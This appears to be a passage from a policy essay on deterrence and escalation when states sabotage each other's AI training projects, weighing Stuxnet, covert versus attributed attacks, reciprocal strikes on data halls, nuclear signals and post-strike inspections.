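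The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. It changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings, so the failures looked like ordinary faults. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers discovered the software in 2010, and most observers blamed the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged a role. Iran's president admitted that software had caused trouble in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran did not respond with open military force, and it kept enriching uranium.

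The case fits Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It also suggests why a government might not settle for a cyberattack, since Iran's programme recovered and the United States bombed Natanz fifteen years later.

Covert access could also let the attacker learn the result while both publics remained unaware that anything had happened. Spies or software inside a company's network can report on the checkpoints, the spare chips and the state of the run. Israel was in a similar position in 2007, when it knew that the Syrian reactor was gone but kept nearly everyone else uncertain about what had happened.

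But sabotage can deter a state only if the state knows it happened. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state even if it cannot tell who the saboteur was. That is reasonable, but if the state's engineers blame a bad batch of chips, they will fix the problem and continue.

| What the victim knows | Pressure to retaliate | Warning to the victim |
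|---|---|---|
| It believes that the failure was an accident | None | None |
| It knows that somebody sabotaged the run, but not who | Low, with no enemy to name | Some |
| Its leaders know who did it, but the public does not | Low, as long as nobody talks | Strong |
| The public knows who did it | High | Strong |

The third situation combines a clear warning with an easy exit. It resembles the air war over Korea, in which Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots it was fighting. But in Korea, only governments had to keep the secret. At an AI company, hundreds of employees might notice that something was wrong, and some talk to reporters. A publicly traded company may also have to report the attack to investors unless the US attorney general agrees to a delay. China could keep such a secret more easily than the United States.

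A policy of hidden sabotage also makes real accidents more dangerous. Once each state expects the other to interfere with its training runs, an ordinary failure at a bad moment may look like an attack. With an interruption every few hours, many would look suspicious. A government might retaliate for sabotage that never happened, and the accused state could not prove its innocence without revealing how much access it had to the other's network.

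### What would widen or close the exit

The attacker's public statements would make a large difference, and they are the easiest thing for him to control. He probably could not hide a missile strike for long, because the victim's radars would have tracked the missile, but he could say very little about it. If he does not boast, the victim's leader has no insult to answer. Giving no figure for the delay also spares him embarrassment if the data halls are running again on the tenth day. He would still need to say that the operation was over, as India did in 2016.

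Visible but limited damage would help both leaders. If one hall out of ten burned, the attacker could show his public that he had acted, and the victim's leader could point to the nine intact halls to support a claim that his side can recover. If all ten burned, the victim's leader would have nothing reassuring to say. The attacker's own supporters, meanwhile, might ask what he had achieved if the strike left no visible damage. However, limited damage is less likely to satisfy an attacker who wants to end the project.

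A reply in kind might end the fighting or widen it. India and Pakistan stopped only after Pakistan had openly hit back. A state that lost one data hall could damage one of its attacker's, and everyone would understand that it considered the two sides even. Those losses would be much easier to compare than the religious school and the row of military targets hit in the India-Pakistan clash. This works less well if one country has many more campuses than the other, because the same loss hurts the smaller programme more. It fails altogether if the reply is also meant to disable the attacker's AI project, because then both states would have tried to disable a rival's project and neither would know whether its strike had worked.

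Nuclear signals could encourage either restraint or escalation. They make a second strike more dangerous for the attacker, which is why the attacker in the example stops when $k$ becomes large enough. They also frighten the victim. After the 1969 clashes at Zhenbao, Soviet threats eventually led China to negotiate, but also to put its missiles on alert.

Agreed inspection is the only one of these measures that directly addresses the attacker's uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification, which checks where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. After a strike, inspectors could confirm that a particular kind of project had stopped without publishing how much equipment had survived. Letting them in would look less like surrender if the arrangement also bound the attacker.

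Inspections would be very difficult to arrange after a strike. Iran kept inspectors away from its bombed sites, citing the continuing threat of another attack, and an AI developer would have similar reasons to keep a rival's experts out of a damaged campus full of secrets. Inspectors would also have to establish that nobody had moved the project elsewhere, which means checking sites the strike did not hit. The two governments would probably need to have agreed on the rules and tested them before any clash. The United States and China have at least begun to talk. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
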